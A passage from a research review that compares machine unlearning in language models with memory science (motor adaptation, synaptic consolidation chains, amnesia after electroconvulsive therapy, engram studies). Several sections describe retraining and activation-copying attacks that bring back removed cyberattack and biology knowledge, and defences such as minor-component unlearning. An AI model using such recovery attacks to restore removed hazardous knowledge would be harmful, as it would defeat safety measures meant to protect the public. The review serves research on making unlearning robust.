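| After long training | 0.128 | 0.623 | 0.751 |
| After 4 reversed trials | −0.508 | 0.501 | −0.007 |
| After 5 trials without error | −0.036 | 0.481 | 0.445 |

Four reversed trials bring the output to zero, but they remove only a fifth of the slow component. The fast component offsets the rest, and as it fades, more than half of the original response returns without further teaching. Continuing the reversed training reduces this return. After 15 reversed trials, the slow component falls to 0.27, and the response then climbs back to at most 0.24, compared with 0.46 after four trials. However, the extra trials also push the output below zero, to −0.17. The equivalent in unlearning would be a model that avoids the removed answers more than a retrained model would.

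Smith and colleagues tested the prediction on 14 people. After 15 reversed trials, the robot held each person's hand to within 0.6 millimetres of a straight path, so there was almost no error to learn from. At first people barely pushed sideways, or pushed in the direction they had just practised. Within 10 to 20 trials they were again pushing in the direction they had learned first, and by trial 90 most of that push had faded.

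The experiment also counted against a rival model, in which one component learns increases and the other learns decreases. Both models predict faster relearning (savings), but the basic form of the rival predicts no return when errors are absent. The return therefore helped distinguish the two models more than savings would have.

The model does produce savings, and the equations show where they come from. If the two components cancel, so that $x_f=-x_s$, the output after one trial of relearning is

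$$x(n+1)=(A_s-A_f)\,x_s(n)+(B_f+B_s)\,e(n).$$

The first term is the advantage from the hidden memory, and the second is what a beginner would gain. The advantage here is about 0.20, so the first trial takes the output to 0.43 instead of 0.23. If both components forgot at the same rate, the first term would be zero even if their learning rates differed, and the memory would not return by itself.

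The comparison with ordinary networks has a problem here, because their weights do not fade between training steps. Many training procedures include weight decay, but it usually shrinks all the weights by the same fraction. Giving some weights a lower learning rate would protect old learning from a short bout of unlearning, but it would not make that learning reappear as it does in people.

The fast and slow components could plausibly be located in different parts of the cerebellum. Smith and colleagues cite work on rabbits that learned to blink at a signal. A response in the deep cerebellar nuclei developed over days, and its size correlated with the amount of savings after extinction. The cerebellar cortex, which learns faster, may train the nuclei. But behaviour alone is not enough to tell whether the brain works this way, whether both components learn directly from errors, or whether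 each synapse contains both.

Two components are probably too few. *Reduction in Learning Rates Associated with Anterograde Interference* found that old learning held back new learning for longer than a two-component model predicted, and *Timescales of motor memory formation in dual-adaptation* supports an additional "ultraslow" process during long practice.

### Savings without a slow memory

A later experiment separated savings from lasting memory. In *A double dissociation between savings and long-term memory in motor learning*, Hadjiosif, Morehead and Smith (2023) had 40 people move a cursor to a target while a computer rotated the cursor's path by 30 degrees. They occasionally inserted a one-minute pause, and called the adaptation that survived it persistent and the adaptation that disappeared volatile.

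The first results agreed with the two-state model. After 40 trials with the rotation switched off, people had lost about 95% of their overall adaptation but only about 75% of the persistent part. Measuring only ordinary performance would have missed the persistent adaptation that remained. After 800 such trials, both were gone.

People still relearned faster after the 800 trials. By the tenth trial they were correcting for 81% of the rotation, compared with 63% the first time. The volatile part accounted for the whole improvement, rising from 22% to 52%, while the persistent part fell by about ten percentage points. In a separate group of 25 people, however, the persistent part, not the volatile part, led to memory 24 hours later. Hadjiosif and colleagues conclude that savings need not come from a stable old memory. The first round of training may instead have made people quicker to correct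 this kind of error.

A network could change in a similar way. Earlier training might leave the weights in a state where the same lesson produces larger useful changes, even though the weights do not yet encode the answer. This would be a trace of the earlier training, but not a slow copy of what the network had learned. Zhou's experiment with invented facts is evidence against a general improvement at answering such questions, but it does not rule out a readiness to relearn one particular pairing. Deeb and Roger's test is stronger evidence against this explanation, because quicker learning cannot bring back answers that the retraining never contained.

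### Chains of slower and slower variables

Neuroscientists had another reason to propose slow variables inside synapses. If a synapse changes easily, new memories soon overwrite old ones, but if it is hard to change, it records new memories only weakly. In 2005 Stefano Fusi and his colleagues proposed the cascade model, in which a synapse passes through states that are progressively harder to change. In *Computational principles of biological memory* (2015), Benna and Fusi replaced these states with a chain of continuous variables linked in both directions.

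They compare the chain to a row of beakers joined by tubes. The liquid in the first beaker represents the strength of the synapse, the only variable that affects behaviour. Learning pours liquid into it, and the liquid slowly spreads along the row. If $u_k$ is the level in beaker $k$, $C_k$ the beaker's area and $g_{k,k+1}$ the width of the tube to the next one, then

$$C_k\frac{du_k}{dt}=g_{k-1,k}\,(u_{k-1}-u_k)-g_{k,k+1}\,(u_k-u_{k+1}).$$

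For the first beaker, the input from learning replaces the first term. The last beaker leaks slowly. Each beaker has twice the area of the one before it and each tube half the width, so the levels change more slowly further along the row. Five beakers with areas of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 can therefore roughly replace 31 equal ones.

The chain's benefit is that memories fade more slowly. With $N$ synapses, a new memory stands out from the noise of the others by a factor of about $\sqrt N$. In the chain this factor shrinks as $1/\sqrt t$, where $t$ is the number of memories stored since, so the memory sinks into the noise when $\sqrt N/\sqrt t=1$, or $t=N$. *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (2024) contrasts this with earlier models, in which the factor shrinks as $1/t$, which gives $t=\sqrt N$. *Computational models of long term plasticity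 and memory* (2017) reports the same difference in lifetimes. With a million synapses, and leaving out constants, a memory would outlast a million later ones instead of a thousand. Fading more slowly than $1/\sqrt t$ would not help, because the old memories would then add too much noise.

The beaker model can be extended to deliberate unlearning, which Benna and Fusi did not model. Suppose long training has filled all five beakers to a level of 1, which takes 31 units of liquid. Unlearning empties the first beaker, and the behaviour disappears. But 30 units remain in the others, and if nothing leaks, some flows back into the first until every beaker stands at 30/31, or 97%, of its original level. Removing the memory would mean draining the first beaker for as long as the others kept refilling it. Soon after a single brief lesson, however, nearly all the liquid is still in the first beaker,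 so emptying it removes almost all of the memory.

A chain of this kind would therefore make old behaviours return without being taught again, and make old learning harder to remove than new learning. The calculations of memory lifetime rest on the simplifying assumptions that memories are random and unrelated and that an ideal observer can read every synapse. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Complex Synapses* (2018) put the chain into networks that learn by trial and error, where successive changes are seldom unrelated. It tested whether the chain would reduce forgetting, but did not test the removal of knowledge.

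Memories can also last a long time without any slow variables. In the model from *Stochastic consolidation of lifelong memory* (Shaham, Chandra et al., 2022), every synapse decays at the same rate, but the network reactivates its memories at random and strengthens them each time. Stronger memories are reactivated more often. In one simulation of 8,000 neurons, memories typically lasted 18 times as long as the synaptic decay time. Damage to the network also harmed recent memories more than older ones, the pattern Ribot described.

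Rehearsal of this kind may be a better parallel for a fact that appears in thousands of pretraining documents. It explains why such a fact would be hard to remove, but not why it would come back, because in the model a memory that becomes too weak to retrieve gets no more rehearsal and fades.

### What can be slow in an ordinary network

Most language models have no variables designed to change more slowly than the rest. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, note that pretraining commonly updates all of a model's layers at the same rate. Some layers may still come to change more slowly through training, as the earliest ones perhaps did in the speech networks that lost their first language.

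A single learning rate also does not move the weights equally fast in every direction. Near a minimum of the loss, the distance left to travel along a given direction shrinks after $T$ steps of size $\eta$ to a fraction

$$(1-\eta\lambda)^T\approx e^{-\eta\lambda T},$$

where $\lambda$ is the curvature, a measure of how sharply the loss rises along that direction. Directions with high curvature are fast and those with low curvature are slow. In a layer that multiplies activations by weights, the curvature depends partly on how much the activations vary. The silent channels that Chen and colleagues described are the limiting case, with a curvature of zero.

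Xiao and colleagues measured something related in Llama-3.1-8B, using the directions of activations instead of weights. They recorded the outputs of all 32 layers' feed-forward blocks on the forget set and found the directions along which these outputs varied most. A few dominant directions accounted for most of the variation, leaving a long tail of minor ones. Let $v_k$ be the $k$th direction and $\sigma_k^2$ the variance along it, and let $h_o$, $h_u$ and $h_r$ be the activations before unlearning, after unlearning and after retraining. The fraction of the change that retraining reverses is

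$$\frac{\langle h_u-h_r,\,v_k\rangle}{\langle h_u-h_o,\,v_k\rangle}\approx 1-e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T},$$

where $T$ is the number of retraining steps and $c$ a constant. The approximation treats the network as linear near its original weights.

Suppose $c\,\sigma_k^2$ is 0.5 for a dominant direction and 0.005 for a minor one with a hundredth of the variance. Ten steps of retraining reverse 99% of the change in the dominant direction and 5% in the minor one. Reversing 90% takes about 5 steps in the dominant direction and 460 in the minor one.

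The same theory predicts that unlearning moves the activations mostly along the dominant directions, because the squared change is also proportional to $\sigma_k^2$. Measurements matched this prediction for NPO and RMU as well as for gradient ascent. Retraining often reversed more than 90% of the change in the dominant directions, while the smaller changes in the minor directions were more likely to remain.

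### Unlearning in the minor directions

Xiao and colleagues designed Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) to exploit this. Before calculating the unlearning loss, MCU subtracts the part of the activations that lies along their average direction and the other most dominant directions, so the loss acts mainly on the minor directions.

They combined MCU with several other methods. MLP Breaking pushes the outputs of the feed-forward blocks to be at right angles to the original ones. CIR removes widely shared directions from the weight updates. SAM is meant to keep small changes to the weights from undoing the unlearning. The table gives the results for the cyberattack questions. The original model scored 57.6% on these questions and 65.1% on general knowledge.

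| Method | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after retraining | General knowledge after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8% | 53.9% | 49.3% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 61.8% |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 26.0% | 52.0% | 60.4% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + SAM | 26.2% | 28.5% | 65.3% |

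With the best combination that included MCU, accuracy rose by less than six points, compared with 26 for RMU. But adding MCU alone to RMU made little difference, and most of the improvement came with CIR. A combination without MCU had the lowest accuracy after retraining, although on biology questions the combination with MCU scored lower (26.4%, compared with 31.4% with SAM). The cyberattack test used only about 40 held-out questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

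MLP Breaking with CIR had pushed accuracy below chance, which exaggerates its later rise, so other comparisons support the idea more directly. Xiao and colleagues compared two versions that both started at about 24%, and retraining raised accuracy to 38.9% without MCU and 32.6% with it. Accuracy after retraining also depended on which directions were subtracted: 31.6% for the 32 most dominant, 36.9% for the next 32 and 37.6% for 32 random ones.

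All this is evidence that changes in minor directions are hard to reverse. The evidence that the trace was in those directions to begin with is indirect. Retraining mostly restored the dominant directions, yet it brought back answers that the retraining data did not contain. Xiao and colleagues argue that dominant directions carry what many texts have in common, while minor ones carry what is specific to each text. If so, the answers may have survived in the minor directions and become usable again once retraining restored the shared structure.

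But nobody in this work checked which directions carried a given answer. One test would be to scramble only the minor components in the original model and see whether it lost its answers to individual questions. Another would be to copy those components into a model that had never learned the facts. *Representational Inertia* copied whole activations from the original model, so its results cannot separate the effect of the minor components from that of the dominant ones.

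MCU could also succeed without removing anything, because an inhibitor placed in a slow direction would last longer than one in a fast direction, whatever it was hiding. Xiao and colleagues tried a stronger attack in which they trained the unlearned model to reproduce the original model's activations on four-fifths of the questions. Accuracy on the remaining questions returned to 58.6% in the model unlearned by gradient ascent, but only to 35.8% with MLP Breaking and CIR, and to 28.7% when they added MCU. A simple inhibitor might have failed under this attack, but the attack also relies on gradient descent, which may be slow in the same directions. Rounding the weights would be a useful further test because it involves no gradients, but Xiao and colleagues leave it for later work.

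In the two-state model, the brain's slow component learns slowly whatever the robot does, whereas a direction in a network is slow only for certain data. The formula for recovery assumes that the retraining text has much the same dominant directions as the forget set, so text with a different pattern of variation could quickly reverse changes that looked permanent in an earlier test.

The account predicts that unlearning will remove a fact learned in a short fine-tuning run more completely than one learned in pretraining. If minor directions change slowly, only long training can store much of a fact in them. A fair test would need two facts that start out equally strong, and Xiao and colleagues did not compare facts by when the model learned them.

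### Networks with built-in timescales

Some newer designs have parts that change at different speeds. Behrouz and colleagues describe an ordinary deployed language model as having two extremes, an attention mechanism that responds to each new piece of text and feed-forward weights that hold much of the model's knowledge and never change. Their alternative, the continuum memory system, replaces the feed-forward blocks with a series of blocks that update at different frequencies. The frequently updated blocks adapt quickly but soon lose what they have stored, while the rarely updated ones hold more lasting knowledge.

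The aim is to let models keep learning after deployment. Behrouz and colleagues consider it an advantage that such a system can partly recover forgotten knowledge, but this would be a fault in unlearning. Their experiments cover learning new languages and classes, answering questions about new documents and handling long texts, but not unlearning. *Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys this and many other memory designs but excludes ordinary pretrained weights, where most of the evidence on unlearning comes from.

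*Learning, Fast and Slow*, by Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, draws the division differently, treating a model's parameters as slow weights and the text in its prompt as fast weights, and optimising both. The resulting model stays closer to the original than one trained through its parameters alone, by up to 70% on one measure, and forgets less. Under this division, the plainest case of fast suppression is an instruction in the prompt. If nothing else prevents a behaviour, deleting the instruction brings the behaviour back in full.

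Pattichis and Dovrolis (2026), in *Continual Knowledge Updating in LLM Systems*, apply the Benna–Fusi chain to a memory outside the language model. Their design, Memini, stores links between concepts that occur together in documents. Each link has a fast value $F$, which the system reads, and a slow value $S$, which it never reads directly:

$$\frac{dF}{dt}=I(t)-\frac{F}{\tau_F}-C\,(F-S),$$
$$\frac{dS}{dt}=C\,(F-S)-\frac{S}{\tau_S}.$$

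$I(t)$ is the input when the two concepts appear together, $C$ is the coupling strength, and the two $\tau$ terms are decay times. Memini has been tested only in an initial check on a stream of Wikipedia documents. Pattichis and Dovrolis do not discuss unlearning experiments.

The equations nevertheless predict that a link will partly return if someone deletes only its fast value. With decay times of 10 and 1,000 and a coupling of 0.1, a fast value reset to 0 while the slow value is 1 climbs back to about 0.27 within nine units of time, without any new document. An operator can prevent this by setting both values to zero, because the link is stored as a separate entry, which is not true of a fact in a language model's weights.

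## Amnesia after electroconvulsive therapy: what is lost and what returns

A memory system with fast and slow components should lose new content more easily than old content. Electroconvulsive therapy (ECT) allows a rough test of this in people. A doctor passes an electric current through the head of an anaesthetised patient to cause a seizure, usually two or three times a week for several weeks. Stachura, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *Retrograde autobiographical amnesia following electroconvulsive therapy in patients treated for depression*, report that about 1.4 million people receive ECT each year. Many lose memories from before the treatment. Doctors schedule ECT in advance, so researchers can test a patient's memory beforehand, which they can't do when an accident causes the amnesia.

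How a seizure disturbs memory is uncertain, but the way doctors give ECT makes a large difference to the amnesia. Martin, Gálvez and Loo (2015), in *Predicting Retrograde Autobiographical Memory Changes Following Electroconvulsive Therapy*, cite evidence that the loss is worse with more treatments, longer pulses of current, and electrodes on both temples (bitemporal ECT) rather than only on the right side of the head (right unilateral ECT). Electrode placements that stimulate the temporal lobes less, and so probably stimulate the hippocampus less, do less harm to memory. Depression also affects memory, but McElhiney et al. (1995), in *Autobiographical memory and mood*, found that the size and persistence of the amnesia depended on how patients received ECT, not on changes in their depression.

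### Recent memories and old ones

Squire, Slater and Chace reported in 1975 that ECT spares old memories. They tested patients on television programmes that had run for a single season. After five treatments, patients remembered less about programmes from roughly the previous three years, while their memory of programmes from 4 to 17 years earlier had not changed.

Squire, Slater and Miller used a similar test in a 1981 study that followed patients for longer. They gave 18 patients the names of 25 programmes and counted the accurate details each patient recalled about the plots, characters and actors. The older and newer programmes had similar viewing figures, so the patients had probably had similar exposure to both. After the fifth bitemporal treatment, recall of programmes from the previous one to three years was clearly worse, but recall of older programmes was not. The recent memories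 had partly returned a week after the last treatment, and seven months after it the patients recalled about as much as they had before ECT.

How old a memory must be to escape amnesia after ECT depends on the test. Fifteen patients did worse after ECT on multiple-choice questions about news events since 1950, even when the events were from many years before. Squire, Slater and Miller note that the amnesia reached back about two years in one earlier study and about seven in another, and they attribute the difference to the tests.

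Systems consolidation can explain the age gradient. If the seizures mainly disrupt the hippocampus, they should do most harm to memories that the cortex cannot yet support by itself. Multiple trace theory can also explain the gradient. It holds that the brain stores another trace of an event each time a person recalls it, so an old memory has more traces and a partial disruption is less likely to affect them all. The theories differ most over detailed memories of single experiences, which, according to multiple trace theory, depend on the hippocampus for life. Consistent with this, two patients with damage to both medial temporal lobes had severe loss of autobiographical memory from every period of their lives, while their general knowledge was relatively intact.

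The ECT results do not show which theory is correct. Ten of the patients in the 1981 study answered questions about their own past, giving a median of 42 details about remote events before treatment and a median of 40 when tested seven months later, with a slight dip in between. This seems to favour systems consolidation. But most of the questions were about things like the names of teachers and classmates, which are closer to general knowledge than to the memory of a single experience.

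The recovery is harder to reconcile with the simplest version of systems consolidation. If the hippocampus had held the only usable copy of a two-year-old memory and the seizures had erased it, the memory could not have returned within seven months. Most of the lost memories must have been still stored but inaccessible. Age also does not always protect a memory. ECS, the equivalent shock in laboratory animals, can disrupt an old memory that the animal has just reactivated.

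Memories from the days before treatment did not fully return. Before ECT, the same ten patients recalled a median of 15.5 details about three more recent events, compared with 5.5 shortly afterwards and 8 at seven months. Most of the lasting loss concerned the day they had entered hospital, on average 11 days before treatment began. They also recalled less about the Watergate scandal, while their memory of a Christmas more than a year before ECT had largely returned. Synaptic consolidation takes only hours, so a lasting loss of memories formed 11 days before treatment would have to involve a slower process. A memory's age therefore seems to affect both how easily ECT disrupts it and whether it comes back.

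### The dispute over permanent loss

Squire writes in *Memory Functions as Affected by ECT* that whether ECT permanently impairs memory remains in dispute, although the question looks simple to answer by experiment. One difficulty is that people who have never had ECT also forget.

Jelovac, Landau and colleagues (2025), in *Retrograde amnesia following electroconvulsive therapy for depression*, measured how much of their personal memories patients lose after ECT. They studied 210 people, comparing patients who received right unilateral or bitemporal ECT with hospital patients who had moderate to severe depression and had never had ECT. Each patient described a set of personal memories at the start. The researchers counted how many of the same details the patient gave within days of the last treatment and again three months after it. They tested the controls at similar intervals.

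The controls failed to repeat 24% to 25% of their original details. Relative to controls, right unilateral ECT lowered the share repeated by 7 to 10 percentage points and bitemporal ECT lowered it by 18 to 21. Out of 100 original details, a patient might repeat roughly 75 without ECT, 67 after right unilateral treatment and 56 after bitemporal treatment. A before-and-after comparison without controls would attribute all of the missing details to ECT.

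The gap between patients and controls was no smaller after three months. Jelovac and colleagues found a similar pattern in an earlier randomised trial of right unilateral ECT for bipolar depression. At the end of treatment, patients given ECT repeated 72.9% of their memories, compared with 80.8% for those on medication. Six months after ECT, the figures were 64.3% and 72.3%.

The studies used different measures, which may help explain why these results seem to conflict with the recovery that Squire, Slater and Miller reported. The 1981 interviews counted every accurate detail, including new ones, so a patient who had lost some memories but added others would appear to have recovered. Jelovac and colleagues counted only details that the patient had given at the start. The earlier comparison also had only ten patients and seven controls for personal memories, too few to reliably detect a gap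 of eight percentage points.

Because patients in the 2025 study were not randomly assigned to ECT, Jelovac and colleagues compared patients with similar propensity scores, which estimate how likely each patient was to receive ECT. The scores took account of seven characteristics, including age, education and severity of depression. The analysis left out some ECT patients who had no comparable controls, so the results apply best to less severely ill people. Some patients also dropped out before the three-month test.

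Stachura and colleagues combined evidence from 22 studies that measured memory loss and 20 that collected patients' accounts. Memory loss was 0.73 standard deviations worse after ECT than after other treatments, with a plausible range of 0.15 to 1.31. It was 0.29 standard deviations worse after bilateral ECT than after right unilateral ECT. Comparing patients before and after treatment gave larger losses, 0.77 for right unilateral and 1.16 for bilateral ECT, but these figures include ordinary forgetting. Results differed between studies mainly because they used different memory tests, and few studies tested patients long after treatment.

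Some patients said that memories had taken years to return, and some described relearning facts about themselves. A patient who has relearned from relatives what happened at a wedding may answer questions about it correctly without having recovered any memory of the day. Correct answers therefore don't show that the memory has returned, and the same problem arises when an unlearned network is retrained on the removed facts.

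### Reminders after ECT and ECS

A reminder can reveal a memory that a person fails to recall unaided. When patients in the 1981 study left out a detail they had mentioned in the first interview, Squire and colleagues reminded them of it and asked whether it was familiar. Shortly after ECT, patients needed a median of 13 reminders, compared with 6 for the controls. At seven months, the two groups needed about the same number.

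The controls recognised every detail. The ECT patients failed to recognise a detail 51 times shortly after treatment and 69 times at seven months, and 38 of those 69 failures concerned the day they entered hospital. Some of these memories may have been lost, or some of the original details may have been wrong, since nobody had checked them. The ECT patients may also have been less willing to say a prompt was familiar. Even successful recognition is weak evidence that a memory trace survived, because the interviewer had supplied the answer.

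Martin and colleagues found another hint of a retrieval problem. Among 55 patients given right unilateral ECT, those who repeated fewer of their old memories had also declined more at listing words that begin with a given letter (a correlation of 0.55). Listing words depends partly on retrieval. However, the correlation was only 0.11 among the 19 patients given bitemporal ECT, and the tests took place within three days of the last treatment.

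Experiments on rats allow better control over what an animal has learned. In a typical experiment, a rat receives a footshock after entering or stepping onto part of an apparatus, and ECS follows at once. The next day the rat goes back without hesitation, as if it had forgotten the shock. Lewis, Misanin and Miller reported in 1968 that such rats avoided the place again after a reminder footshock outside the apparatus. Miller and Springer confirmed in 1972 that a reminder could restore the avoidance, and argued that ECS had interfered with retrieval rather than storage.

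The second shock does not teach the rat where the first one took place, and the same footshock does not make untrained rats avoid the apparatus. But Gold, Haycock, Macri and McGaugh pointed out in 1973 that it might strengthen a weak memory. They gave rats weak training and no ECS, and found that a later footshock elsewhere increased avoidance in these rats too. ECS may therefore have destroyed most of the memory, and the reminder may have added enough general fear to what remained for the rat to act on it.

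Both explanations require some memory of the original place to have survived, so neither supports complete removal, but they differ over how much survived. In the experiment by de Hoz and colleagues, a platform in the wrong place restored rats' memory of the right one. This is better evidence that the memory was largely intact, because the reminder pointed the rats to the wrong place.

### Switching on the cells that took part in learning

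Researchers can also try to activate a memory from inside the brain. *How Does the Sparse Memory “Engram” Neurons Encode the Memory* describes the usual technique, which uses mice genetically modified to produce a light-sensitive protein in active neurons, but only when the drug doxycycline is absent. Researchers withdraw the drug during learning to label the neurons active at that time. Blue light can then make these engram cells fire.

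Ortega-de San Luis and Ryan describe the 2015 experiment in which this method restored a fear memory after a protein-synthesis blocker had caused amnesia. *Synaptic Ensemble Underlying the Selection and Consolidation of Neuronal Circuits during Learning* explains that the result was surprising because the drug had prevented the synaptic strengthening that normally follows learning, yet activating the right group of cells still made the mice freeze. The strengthening seemed necessary for an ordinary cue to retrieve the memory, but not for the memory to exist.

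Roy and colleagues extended this work in 2017, in *Silent memory engrams as the basis for retrograde amnesia*. Light could still bring back the fear eight days after learning, though weak light produced only a partial response. The engram cells also kept their functional connections with one another. When the researchers raised the level of a protein that increases the number of dendritic spines, the small outgrowths on which many synapses form, the ordinary cue could again trigger the memory.

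Light has also revived memories that mice lost without being given a drug. In *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development*, mice received shocks in a chamber when they were 17 days old. Mice normally forget what they learn at that age. At 63 days, they froze in a different chamber whenever light activated the cells labelled in infancy. Mice that had visited the first chamber without receiving shocks did not freeze. In *A short-term memory trace persists for days in the mouse hippocampus*, mice were weakly trained on where objects were and could no longer use that memory the next day. Light restored their preference for exploring the object that had moved.

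The objection about new teaching also applies here when the test comes after the stimulation. *Restoring access to long-term social recognition memories disrupted by sleep deprivation* describes mice that had failed to remember another mouse. Two days after researchers used light to activate the relevant cells, the mice recognised the other mouse without further stimulation. The study suggests that the activation may have acted like a learning event. New learning is a less likely explanation for the infant mice, which froze while the light was on and received no shock in the test chamber.

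Another problem is that the label is a record, created by the experimenter, of which cells were active during learning, and an amnesic brain may have no equivalent. Activating those cells with light therefore shows that their connections to the fear response have survived, but not that the brain could have found the cells unaided. The same problem arose when researchers copied a language model's original activations into an unlearned version. Reminder experiments avoid it because they use no stored label.

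Chen, Cai and colleagues (2014), in *Reinstatement of long-term memory following erasure of its behavioral and synaptic expression in Aplysia*, questioned whether particular synapses are needed to store a memory. *Aplysia* is a sea slug that withdraws more strongly from a touch after a series of shocks. The researchers grew its sensory and motor neurons together in a dish and treated them with serotonin, which imitates the training and makes new synaptic endings grow. Two memory-blocking treatments brought the number of endings back to its original value, but some of the original endings had disappeared and some of the new ones remained. In live animals, the same treatments removed the stronger withdrawal, but a shortened course of training, which produced no lasting change in untrained animals, brought it back.

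In *The molecular memory code and synaptic plasticity*, Gershman (2022) uses the distinction between storage and expression to question much of the standard evidence that synapses store memories. Weakening or strengthening synapses in the amygdala can switch a fear memory off and on, but this would also happen if the memory were stored inside the cells and the synapses were needed only to express it in behaviour. Gershman proposes that molecules within neurons store a model of how the world works, while synapses store a fast, approximate method for drawing conclusions from it. The molecular part of the proposal is speculative.

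After training, an ordinary neural network stores information only in its weights. If its knowledge survives but its answers disappear, the weights must contain both the knowledge and whatever blocks it. Storage and access can be separated only across different weights, layers or directions, and a single weight may be involved in both.

### Random birthdays and facts from pretraining

The age gradient after ECT suggests that unlearning should remove recently learned content from networks more completely than content from pretraining, which should be more likely to return. Deeb and Roger found such a difference with their retraining test. The recovery rate for facts from pretraining was at least 88%. They also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on randomly generated names and birth years and then made it unlearn them. Recovery was below 35% both after gradient ascent with a retain term and after training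 on wrong answers.

A recovery rate of 35% is close to no recovery. If the original model scored nearly 100%, that rate would mean an accuracy of about 35%, and a model that had never learned the birthdays scored 31.2% after the same retraining. In an earlier version of the experiment, the birthdays did return. A reviewer's question then led Deeb and Roger to discover that some names appeared more than once with different birthdays. Most of the recovery disappeared after they replaced the duplicates.

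Deeb and Roger tested whether retraining a model on some birthdays can bring back others that it still stores. They taught the model a set of birthdays while changing only the first half of its layers, until it scored 98%. They then made it unlearn some of them while changing only the second half, so the facts were still stored in the first. Unlearning lowered accuracy to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays quickly raised it to 83%. Retraining can therefore recover hidden birthdays, at least when they are hidden this way. This counts against the explanation that the earlier retraining failed only because random birthdays have nothing in common.

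Recovery depended on the unlearning method as well as the age of the facts. It was still high for the birthdays after RMU, which can evidently suppress even recent content without removing it. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that further training easily reverses, but they note that they tested only one set of fine-tuned facts.

Birthdays taught by fine-tuning also differ from facts about historical events in ways other than when the model learned them. They are invented, they appeared less often in training, and none of the model's other knowledge depends on them.

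### Fine-tuned and pretrained knowledge in image models

Models that answer questions about pictures show a similar difference. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared real faces and landmarks with invented ones. Two models had learned the real examples in pretraining, and the researchers added the invented ones by fine-tuning. They applied NPO to both kinds of example with the same settings. Performance on the invented examples dropped sharply within the first pass through the forget set, but declined much more slowly on the real ones.

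Chew and colleagues suggest that pretrained knowledge is harder to remove because it is more entangled with other useful knowledge. Their mathematical argument starts from $\gamma$, the amount by which the score on the removed concept has to fall. For fine-tuned knowledge, going back to the weights from before fine-tuning removes the concept without harming anything the model knew earlier. For pretrained knowledge, they prove under certain assumptions that the score on other concepts must fall by at least

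$$\frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2}-\frac{\varepsilon_0\gamma}{K},$$

where $\mu$, $K$ and $\varepsilon_0$ are constants and the whole expression is positive. The part about fine-tuned knowledge is true by construction, because the earlier weights never contained the concept. It does not show that NPO or gradient ascent will find its way back to them.

*PULSE* (Kawakami, Egashira and colleagues, 2025) measured how much unlearning damages a model's general ability. Removing 50 invented people the model had learned by fine-tuning lowered its score on a broad test of image understanding by at most about 10%, while removing 20 celebrities it knew from pretraining lowered the score by more than 90%. Part of this difference may come from the procedure, because the researchers taught and removed the invented people using small added matrices, which limit how the weights can change. They mention no such limit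 for the celebrities.

One result in the same study may reflect lost access to knowledge. After gradient ascent, a model correctly answered only 9.6% of questions that came with a picture of the person, but 35.2% of questions that gave the person's name in text. Kawakami and colleagues suggest that unlearning may have broken only the link between the image and the knowledge.

Neither study retrained its models to see whether the removed knowledge would return. They show that pretrained knowledge is slower or harder to suppress, but only Deeb and Roger's experiment shows it coming back.

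### Repetition without a difference in age

In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) trained small language models from scratch on 10,000 invented biographies to isolate the effect of repetition. One group appeared ten times as often as the rest, with the same facts in varied wording. The models saw all the groups mixed together throughout training, so none was older than another. After training, they answered about 80% of questions correctly for both common and rare biographies.

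Krishnan and colleagues then made the models unlearn the answers to questions about one group or the other. In the smallest model, scores on questions about people's employers fell below 20 out of 100 for both groups. But when the model had to complete a biography instead, it retained about 20 points more for the common group, so repeated facts that it no longer gave in answer to questions could still be retrieved with a different prompt. This gap between questions and biographies grew with model size. Training the models to reply that they did not know hid the answers even more superficially, since biography completion scores never fell below 98.

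The pattern was similar for real facts in OLMo-7B, an open model whose pretraining text anyone can search. Krishnan and colleagues counted how often the two parts of a fact, such as a country and its capital, occurred close together in that text. The common facts were at least 100 times as frequent as the rare ones, and they were harder to unlearn. Frequency is not the only difference between them, because a well-known capital also has many more connections to other information in the model.

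Repetition alone can therefore make content resist removal, which makes it harder to treat the age of a memory as evidence of a slow store. The television tests partly addressed this by using single-season programmes, which gave people similar exposure at first, but nobody could control how often people thought about a programme afterwards.

### Order without a difference in content

In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) varied the order of training while keeping its content and amount the same. They fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models in four stages: following instructions, facts about invented authors, mathematics, and refusing unsafe requests. Refusal training came first, second, third or last. They then made each model unlearn the refusals with three methods that use only the forget set.

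In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, the refusals were hardest to remove when they were learned last. If age protected learning, they should have been easiest to remove then. The table gives the fall in the average log probability of a refusal after one pass of unlearning with gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B. A larger fall means faster unlearning.

| Position of the refusal stage | Fall in log probability |
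|---|---|
| First | 14.9 |
| Second | 7.2 |
| Third | 8.2 |
| Last | 2.9 |

Yu and colleagues call this a recency effect. It is the reverse of what Squire and colleagues found in ECT patients, but the gradient is not smooth, because the order of the other three positions varied between models. One possible explanation is that the later stages had already disturbed the refusals before unlearning began. All four stages were part of fine-tuning, so the experiment did not compare fine-tuning with pretraining. It measured how quickly a behaviour disappeared, not whether it would come back.

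The order of training matters for a mathematical reason too. Suppose two linear models have learned the same data in different orders, so that their weights differ by $\Delta_0$ along some direction that affects their answers on the forget set. Each step of gradient ascent multiplies that difference by $1+m$, where $m$ depends on the step size and the data. After $t$ steps,

$$\Delta_t=(1+m)^t\,\Delta_0.$$

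If $m$ is 0.1, the difference becomes about 117 times as large after fifty steps. Two models with the same data but different histories therefore give very different answers, and at most one of them can match the retrained model. The proof applies only to unlearning that does not use the retain set.

The order of training also affected how much a model forgot. Yu and colleagues taught a Llama model two wordings of the same unsafe answer along with a refusal, in six different orders, and then made it unlearn one wording. Only that wording became less likely in four of the orders, while both wordings became less likely in the other two.

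### Separating age, repetition and associations

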